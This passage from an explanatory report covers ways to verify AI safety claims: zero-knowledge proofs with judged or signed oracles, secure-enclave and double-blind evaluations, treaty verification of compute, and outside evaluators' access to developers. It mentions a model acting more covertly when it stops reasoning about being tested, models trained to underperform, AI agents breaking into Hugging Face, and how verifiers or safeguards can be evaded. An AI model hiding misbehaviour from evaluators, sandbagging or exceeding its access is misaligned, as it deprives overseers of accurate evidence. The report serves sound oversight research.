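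The developer can limit what the verifier learns by proving a less detailed claim. A certificate that the model complied with at most 2% of 1,000 requests conveys one bit of information, yes or no. The exact number of harmful answers conveys at most ten bits. A list of verdicts, one for each request, conveys about 141 bits if a random 2% of the answers are harmful. The full text of the answers conveys far more.

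Small disclosures also add up. If one certificate shows 20 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and another shows 19 for the same list with one request removed, the model must have given a harmful answer to that request. Or suppose a verifier can name any value and get a proof of whether the model's probability of answering "Sure" exceeds it. By halving the range each time, the verifier can find the probability to within one part in a million with 20 proofs. These leaks occur even though each proof is zero-knowledge, so the developer has to decide how many claims it will prove and who may choose them.

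### When the claim depends on a judge

A proof system needs a calculation that can be written down in full, but the 2% claim also needs a judge, who may be a human expert. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims of this kind, which they call oracle-aided computations. An oracle is anything the computation can query without seeing how it works, such as a person, a laboratory experiment or a model available only through queries. The claim has the form "there is a secret w for which D^f(x, w) = 1", where x is public, f is the oracle and D is a procedure that may query it.

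In the running example, w would be the weights, and x would include the list of requests and a commitment to the weights. D would run the model on each request, query the judge about each answer, and accept if at most 2% were harmful. One example from Chiesa and colleagues is a company that has designed a drug and wants to convince a partner that it works. The secret is the molecule's structure, and the oracle is the laboratory test.

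Not every such claim has a zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier may work for much longer than the original computation took. Some claims do not even allow witness hiding, a weaker kind of secrecy in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but not enough to recover all of it or find another secret that would also pass.

Their counterexample is a table of random zeros and ones, with m columns and 2^m rows. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and its secret is that row's label. Anyone who knows the label can check the claim by looking up m entries. Without it, the row is very hard to find. If m is 40, the table has about 1.1 trillion rows, and a search through a million of them has about a one in a million chance of finding a given row. To look up an entry, the verifier has to name its row, just as the partner would have to submit the molecule to test it.

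The proof compares two tables:

1. Suppose the real table has no row of zeros, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a row at random and runs the honest prover's program, but feeds it zeros whenever it looks up that row.
2. Imagine a second table that is identical except that this row really does contain only zeros. There the claim is true, and an honest prover would send exactly the same messages.
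3. A sound and complete protocol must make the verifier reject with the real table and accept with the imagined one.
4. The tables differ only in that row. A verifier that never looks there sees the same thing in both cases and reaches the same verdict.
5. An honest proof must therefore lead the verifier to look up the row, and to do that it has to know the label, which is the secret.

A random table has no row of zeros about 37% of the time. From this, Chiesa and colleagues show that for large tables, the chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and leaking the secret must add up to more than 36%. So at least one of the three must exceed 12%, however long the protocol runs.

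Adding a second prover does not help. In a debate, one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it in front of a verifier. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can simply tell the verifier. If only the defender knows it, the verifier could run the honest attacker's program itself, which turns the debate back into a proof with one prover. (This argument assumes that the attacker's program is efficient.)

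The theorem shows that some claims cannot be proved without revealing the secret, but not that every claim involving a judge must reveal everything. The table is a worst case because each question to the oracle contains the whole secret. In the running example, the questions contain the model's answers, not its weights. By the same reasoning, a verifier that never put any of those answers to the judge could not catch a developer that lied about the verdicts, so the verifier would have to see some of the answers, which might include dangerous instructions, but not the weights. If the expert judged the model by its activations instead, the questions would contain the model's internals too.

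### A judge who signs the verdicts

Secrecy becomes possible again if the oracle signs its answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. When the prover asks question q, a signed oracle returns the answer a and a signature on the pair (q, a). The verifier can then check that the answer is genuine without asking the question.

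Handing over the signed questions and answers would reveal the questions, so Chiesa and colleagues have the prover show in zero knowledge that it holds a secret and a complete set of signed answers that together make D accept. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so ordinary proof systems can handle it. To prove a false claim, the prover would need at least one wrong answer in the set and would have to forge the signature on it. The construction works for every oracle-aided computation and assumes only that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

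For the 2% claim, an independent expert would read the 1,000 answers and sign each verdict. The developer would then prove that the committed weights produced those answers and that the expert marked at most 20 as harmful. The public would see neither the answers nor the weights, and everyone would have to trust the expert to sign honestly and keep the signing key secret. The construction also assumes that the oracle, here the expert, always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If the verdicts varied, the developer could submit an answer repeatedly and keep the most favourable signature. The expert would therefore need to record earlier verdicts and reuse them.

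### Short proofs of long tasks

Signatures also help with checking work that takes a very long time. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) considers AI systems that keep working and consulting outside sources. The goal is a short proof that the prover can update after each step without storing or repeating the earlier ones.

They start from a limit that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved. For oracle-aided computations in general, no proof lets the verifier query the oracle far fewer times than the computation did. Suppose an agent's record contains 10,000 replies from outside services, and the developer has changed one from "permission refused" to "permission granted". A verifier that rechecks 100 replies at random has a 1% chance of finding the change.

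One way around the limit is to consider only robust claims, for which a false result requires at least a share ε of the oracle's answers to be wrong. The spot check relies on the same property. A developer that reports 2% when the true figure is 5% has to falsify 3% of all verdicts, so ε is 0.03. If the true figure is 2.1%, it only has to falsify 0.1%. For robust claims, the verifier in Goldwasser and Kalai's system needs a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε, and the proof's length grows with the logarithm of the running time.

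Incremental proofs require every intermediate result to be robust, as well as the final one. An exact running count of harmful answers is not robust, because a single false verdict makes it wrong. The final decision on whether the count stayed under the limit can still be robust.

When the oracle signs its answers, Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs don't require robustness, so they work even if one wrong answer would have changed the result. Anyone can check such a proof without consulting the oracle. This would suit an agent whose tools sign their replies, because several auditors could check the same proof long after the task ended. These proofs aim to be short and easy to update, whereas the signed construction of Chiesa and colleagues also keeps the secret hidden but requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages.

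### If the verifier has the weights

If the verifier can read the weights, the developer has no secrecy left to protect, but the proof is still sound because soundness limits what a dishonest developer can do, and the developer always knew the weights. If a certified model's weights leak a year later, the certificate is as convincing as before.

A verifier that has the weights may no longer need the certificate. It can check that its copy matches the commitment, run the 1,000 requests itself and count the harmful answers. It can expect identical answers only if it uses the same integer version of the model as the proof did. A proof could still save the verifier work, and would be useful for showing that other people's answers came from those weights. Reading the weights may also expose some backdoors that queries would miss.

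One use of proofs does depend on the weights staying secret. Maheri and colleagues suggest that a company could support a claim of ownership by proving that its model generated a particular image or text. Once other people have the weights, they can produce equally valid proofs, so a proof would still show which model generated the output but not who ran it.

### If the verifier sees part of the computation

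Suppose a grey-box audit gives the verifier the model's activations along with each answer. The simulator then has to produce realistic activations from the answers alone. A simulator that invents its own weights, like the one in TeleSparse, would produce activations that do not match the real model's, so the original secrecy proof no longer covers the whole audit. The developer could redefine the ideal world so that the trusted party also hands over the activations, but that only reclassifies the leak as permitted.

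Such a leak can reveal all of a layer's weights. If a layer multiplies 4,096 numbers by a grid of weights, a verifier that sees the layer's exact inputs and outputs gets a set of linear equations from each token. With 4,096 tokens whose inputs are linearly independent, it can solve for every weight in the layer. 41 answers of 100 tokens each would supply enough tokens.

A commitment can also reveal the weights to a verifier who already knows a lot about them. Suppose the developer has made a small secret change to an open model, and the verifier has narrowed the change down to a million possibilities. If the commitment is a plain hash of the weights, the verifier can hash all million candidates and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by hashing the weights together with a secret random number.

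A proof that meets the definition Chiesa and colleagues use adds nothing to what the verifier already knows, even if the verifier has the activations. The definition lets the verifier start with any outside information and still requires the simulator to reproduce the verifier's view. The developer should therefore assess the leak from the activations separately from the leak from the proof. The extra information does not affect soundness, because it does not make the verifier easier to deceive.

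### If the developer can predict the checks

Other guarantees depend on what the developer can see of the verifier. In the square-root example, a prover that knew the coin tosses could prove a false claim every time. A developer that knows the test requests, or which verdicts the verifier will recheck, can cheat in a similar way. Hiding the weights from the verifier does not reduce this risk.

*VerifyML* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) lets a client check whether a model is fair without seeing its weights or showing its owner the test data. The client and the owner compute each answer together. They split every number x into two random-looking shares that add up to x, and each side holds one share. They do the same with αx, where α is a secret number that the client chooses. If the owner alters its share to raise x by 3, it must also raise αx by 3α to avoid detection. It doesn't know α, so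 its chance of getting this right is about one in p, where p is the large prime that sets the range of the arithmetic.

If the owner learned α, it could change the results without the client noticing. The protection for the weights also depends on an assumption by Xu and colleagues that the client follows the protocol, though it may study everything it receives. The client also learns the model's answers and whatever it can infer from them. Joint computation alone does not stop the owner from entering a different model, so the 2% claim would still need a commitment.

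The robust version of Goldwasser and Kalai's system also gives the verifier a secret key, which hides which oracle answers it will check. They prove that, without such a secret, a checker that makes no random choices needs either long public parameters or many oracle queries, even to check a claim as simple as which of two answers the oracle gave more often. A developer can predict everything such a checker will do and search for a false claim that it will accept.

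Another way many public certificates avoid the need for a secret is by requiring the developer to derive the random challenges by hashing its own commitments. The developer then learns the challenges only after it can no longer change what it committed to. This does not overcome Goldwasser and Kalai's limit, which applies when the public parameters are short and the oracle's answers carry no signatures.

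Repeated use can also reveal a secret key. A developer that can submit unlimited proofs and learn which ones fail could falsify one answer at a time and gradually discover which answers the key checks. After rejecting a proof, the verifier would be wise to generate a new key before checking another.

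## Can secure hardware replace access to the weights?

A developer that proves a test score cryptographically has to see the test requests, because it runs the model itself. A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. If both sides trust the hardware, they can run the test on the model inside the enclave and release only the result, which hides the requests from the developer and the weights from the verifier.

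### How an enclave runs a test

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain where the trust comes from. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. It also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed statement is the attestation, and anyone can check it against the manufacturer's certificate. A test then runs as follows:

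1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code that will run the model, the code that will run the test, and the form of the result.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks for an attestation that includes a random number it has just chosen, so that nobody can replay an old one. It checks that the hashes match the agreed software.
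4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted test. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. Once both sides have approved the run, the enclave carries out the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A hash is of little use unless both sides know which software it identifies. Ideally, the software is public and anyone can rebuild an identical copy from its source code. But a developer may want to hide some of the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide part of its method. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

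The approved list of operations stops hidden code from leaking the test, but it doesn't guarantee honest answers. A developer could use those operations to build a filter that makes the model refuse more often. To support the 2% claim, the evaluator would also need evidence that the same code serves the public.

### A prototype with an open model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which ran the model on an ordinary processor. The enclaves had limited memory, so they used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and stored each weight in 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, XSum of texts to summarize, and ToxicChat of messages that people sent to a chatbot, 1.78% of them jailbreak attempts. The table compares the enclave with three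 ways of running the model without one.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Correct on MMLU | Toxic answers on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

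Using the enclave roughly doubled the cost of running on an ordinary processor, but doing without a graphics processor raised the cost much more. Schnabl and colleagues report that their audits cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor. By their own measurements, that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48. A test with 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the graphics processor. The researchers expected graphics processors with enclave support to reduce the overhead to as low as fivefold.

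For models that do not fit in an enclave, Schnabl and colleagues add a preparation step in which an enclave compresses the model and attests that the smaller copy came from the full one. The developer can then have the copy audited and sell the full model. The attestation does not show that both versions refuse the same requests, so a 2% score would apply only to the copy.

After the audit, the enclave publishes the score with an attestation in a public log. The attestation has to cover the score itself, and the paper says it does. In the pseudocode, however, the attestation covers only the hashes of the model and the test, so a dishonest host could publish a different score.

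When a customer later sends a prompt, the design has a new enclave load the model, compare its hash with the one in the log, and shut down if they differ. Otherwise, the customer receives an answer with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the model's audit score. Anthropic hosts a whitepaper with design principles for such services, which protect users' prompts, the model's weights, or both.

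### The first test with secrets on both sides

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. The model, a lightweight one from 2025, ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's own cloud, using PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

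The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

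According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them. AVERI therefore learned roughly as much about the model as it would have through ordinary query access, but without showing Google its questions. The same secrecy prevented Google from checking AVERI's verdicts. If a developer and an evaluator disagreed about a 2% score, the evaluator would have to reveal some of the prompts, or both would have to accept a judge model running inside the enclave.

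Neither Trask and colleagues nor Isaac and colleagues published a score, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but gives the public no information about how safe the model is.

The protection was also weaker than in the full design. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's software from open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild exact copies of the enclave's operating system, and Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against its users, but in this pilot the cloud company, Google, was also the developer under test.

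Trask and colleagues found that people were a bigger bottleneck than computing power, because the organisations had to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. They do not say how many hours this took. They hope that checking an attestation will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

They also acknowledge that the largest models, which they put at trillions of parameters, need many machines. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would need the memory of 13 H100s. Their next step is to connect many enclaves by encrypted links and to hide the model's architecture as well as its weights.

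Whether this was the first evaluation of its kind depends on how one describes it. Trask and colleagues claim less than Google's headline does, saying they believe they were the first to protect one organisation's "frontier-class" closed model and another's closed benchmark at the same time, although "frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash Lite. None of three earlier projects contradicts that claim. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI tried an earlier version of PySyft, but they used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything to hide. Schnabl and colleagues also used a public model and public tests. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, comes closer, because it had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave.

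### Enclaves compared with cryptographic proofs

Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% on graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put it at 5% to 7% for ordinary use, although they write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting. Even a fast zero-knowledge system needs dozens of times as much computation as the model. An enclave can also run the developer's usual floating-point model, so the score applies to the version that customers use.

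A proof relies on mathematics and on software anyone can inspect, but an attestation is only as reliable as the chip's secret key and the company that certified it. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves, so a developer that owns the machine may be able to read the test or forge the result. An evaluator that suspects the developer of lying should therefore insist on a machine held by a neutral party, or have someone guard the developer's machine. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in a position paper that this technology is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

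Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A dishonest developer would then have to break all of them to produce the same false score on each. But every enclave would hold the developer's weights and the verifier's test, and breaking any one would be enough to steal them, so each added enclave makes theft easier.

An enclave hides the test as well as the weights, so an evaluator can reuse the same requests on the developer's next model. A zero-knowledge proof does not allow this. Neither method hides what the answers reveal. Leaked weights do not undermine a published proof. But if an enclave's signing key leaks, anyone who has it can forge new attestations, and the old ones are credible only if a public log shows that they existed before the leak.

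### Running a white-box test inside

Besides querying the model, the enclave could run a test on the weights and release a single number. For the 2% claim, it might report the share of harmful requests for which the model has more than a 5% chance of starting its answer with "Sure". Or it might retrain a copy on a few harmful examples, report how often the copy complies, and then delete it.

The released result has to be small. A percentage with two decimal places carries less than 14 bits of information. A single token's activations in one layer of width 4,096 take 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, and enough of them would reveal the layer's weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without the weights, and output controls that limit how much they could extract. Even a small output could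 encode secret information, so the developer would still have to review the code that produces it.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has demonstrated part of this. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain then ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight graphics processors. A tool from UK AISI copied the model's activations as each layer ran.

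With the tool attached, the enclave added 33% to the running time for GLM-5.1 and 38% in a second test. These increases were larger than usual because the tool has to interrupt the model between layers. Normally, the graphics processor records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token and replays them on a single instruction. With the tool, the main processor sends the operations one at a time, and the enclave encrypts all that traffic. In the second test, the tool slowed the model much more than the enclave did; the same task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both.

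The demonstration used GLM-5.1, whose weights are public. It shows that the method works on a large model, but not that a developer would accept it for a model whose weights are secret. None of these works reports a white-box test of a closed model in an enclave.

An enclave can replace access to the weights when the evaluator knows in advance which test to run. It works less well for open-ended investigation. A researcher with the weights can notice something odd and try a new analysis within minutes, but in an enclave, the developer has to approve each new program. If code review is already the bottleneck for a simple set of prompts, an investigation that needed fifty programs would be very slow.

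### Checks between rival states

A regulator can fine a company that tampers with an enclave, but a government that signs a treaty with a rival has no such power over it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task in two. Each state must show that its declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check this:

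- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

States could use whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, but nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government. The technical methods could give firmer evidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

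Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects commercial enclaves for this purpose. Rival states are unlikely to believe that a chip company could resist a foreign government, or its own. Cankaya would instead re-run random samples of the declared work:

1. Simple recording devices on the data centre's network capture everything that goes into and out of the AI servers.
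2. The other state receives only signed hashes of these records. The operator keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the other state picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching records into a guarded computer with no outside connection.
4. That computer repeats the calculation with the declared model. It reports only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the outputs match.

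The two sides don't need a digital chip that they both trust, because each side repeats the critical steps on its own hardware and compares the results. Guards and inspectors protect the equipment. Once zero-knowledge proofs are practical, they could replace the guarded computer.

Sampling works well against a state that wants to cheat in secret, because a single discovery exposes it. Suppose a data centre handles a million jobs a day and the other state re-runs one in 1,000. If the cheating state falsifies the records of 3,000 jobs, it has only a 5% chance of escaping detection. The same method could support the 2% claim by showing that the answers users received came from the model that passed the test.

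Cheating could cause a mismatch, but so could a hardware fault or a rounding difference. Cankaya warns that a cheating state could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, and that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation. The two states would need to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate anything unusual. Re-running declared jobs also would not detect a data centre that a state has kept secret.

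*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip.

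The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts recording which data the chip processed and how. Other devices could combine these receipts into a broader claim, such as that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. The devices could also test a model while keeping both the model and the questions secret, as an enclave does. Unlike an ordinary enclave, they could enforce the outcome, for example by blocking further training of a model that exceeded a limit on dangerous capabilities.

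All sides would have to be able to inspect the hardware's design and monitor its supply chain, and its case would have to withstand attacks by governments. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and need occasional physical inspections. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that verification researchers tend to regard hardware as robust but slow to introduce. Cankaya's system avoids that delay because states could add it to chips they already have.

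Petrie and colleagues also concede that the hardware cannot determine whether a model is safe if nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for a machine to check. Even with a precise test, the device would accurately certify the model's score, but that score would be misleading if the developer had trained the model to underperform.

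## How much access do outside evaluators get, and what does the law require?

Most of the checks described so far need something only the developer can grant, such as a fixed version of the model, its chain of thought, or permission to place the model in an enclave. Evaluators have usually obtained such access through private contracts that let the developer decide how much they see and for how long. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some evaluators much more access, but the law still has few rules on what an outsider may see.

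### What evaluators have had to work with

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often got only query access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, and had only days to use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to check the 2% claim, because a verifier needs only about 385 judged answers to tell 2% from 5%, but it is short for designing, debugging and rerunning a new test.

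Access in 2026 varied widely. When UK AISI ran its supply-chain scenarios on GPT-6 Astra, it could read the model's reasoning and switch off the cyber classifiers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, did some of its work from documents. When it reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions were good. An outsider can use such documents to check whether a developer's public account matches its private one, but not whether the private account is true.

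Even deep access is of limited use without enough time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

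### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge worded this way sets no minimum level of access, so it does not by itself let an outsider check any of the four parts of a claim.

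Anthropic began giving METR access in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

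This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

If Anthropic made the 2% claim, METR should be able to inspect the records behind the score and check whether the company released the same model it tested. Without customer data, METR cannot read the answers ordinary users received. Those answers would be the most direct evidence on the other two parts of the claim, that everyone gets the same answers and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

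OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query versions of the model saved during training.
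- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

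Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. The terms do not mention a version without refusals. Transluce can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI declines. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access.

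Apollo works under similar limits. It may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can propose others. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain all these limits publicly as essential to the agreement. The right helps readers because they can give a conclusion less weight if they know which evidence the evaluator never saw.

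Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where an evaluator could see what employees say to each other (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

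These first assessments focus on training and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Transluce can examine whether OpenAI's tests measure what they are meant to, which affects how well a score predicts behaviour in use. Apollo can look for misconduct during internal use. None of the four assessors has been assigned to check that the public gets the model OpenAI tested, or the same answers the assessors get.

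### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasons beyond protecting the weights to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety classifiers may learn how to bypass its safeguards, and that this knowledge could leak. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

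Anthropic adds that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive. These details can also matter to a risk assessment, which has led to disputes about what evaluators may publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, although NDTV says Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

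Other industries have dealt with similar worries by giving auditors temporary accounts, logging what they open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues think AI developers could do the same. They also favour structured access, which lets evaluators run certain grey-box and white-box analyses through an interface or an enclave. They suggest query access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with a significant jump in capabilities, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

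### How much access is enough?

How much access outside evaluators get depends on how dishonest the verifier thinks the developer might be. Brundage and colleagues base their four levels of assurance on this question.

| Level | Duration | Access to the models | Access to the company | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, word probabilities, classifiers on or off | Selected documents and key staff | Any intentional concealment |
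| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, all safeguards removable | Safety records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, training data, continuous monitoring | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
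| 4, very high | Continuous | Weights, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, about $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

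An auditor at the first level can measure a compliance rate itself, but largely takes the company's word for everything else. At the second level, the auditor checks the developer's score by rerunning a sample of its tests. It also compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to help check that they are the same. The auditor should use its grey-box access for this comparison, because tests based on text alone can fail to distinguish a model from its previous release. By the third level, the auditor can also follow how the model behaves after release. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on a third-level audit when the stakes were very high.

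METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to go beyond the first level, but it falls short of the third because it excludes access to the architecture. OpenAI's pilots provide some of the internal information expected at the second level, but visits are short and evaluators can interview only approved staff. The third level also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and equipment.

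Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness has made query access inadequate for some purposes even when the developer is honest. In its experiments with OpenAI's o3 model, covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do this. Apollo therefore asks evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness affects every query-only result, and makes three recommendations:

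1. Evaluators should at least have the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, the ability to retrain it, and versions with reduced safeguards.
2. If a developer has a way of suppressing the model's sense that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to use it too.
3. Outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as the developer's own, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well.

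Apollo calls this white-box access, but a developer could provide all of it through an interface without handing over the weights. The o3 experiment required control over the chain of thought but no view of the model's internals. The case for access to activations depends on how well evaluators can interpret them, and the white-box tools in AuditBench did no better than the best query tools. Equal access is the easiest of the three recommendations to defend, because outsiders cannot properly check a result if they lack the tools the developer used to obtain it.

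### What the law asks for

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have begun to require evidence of properties that nobody outside the developer can verify. For each law or code, they compare the access that its accepted evidence seems to assume with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. The audit gap is how far the assumed access exceeds the routine access on a scale that rises from queries through documents and grey-box access to white-box access and beyond. They rate a gap amber if structured access could close it and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not yet have at scale.

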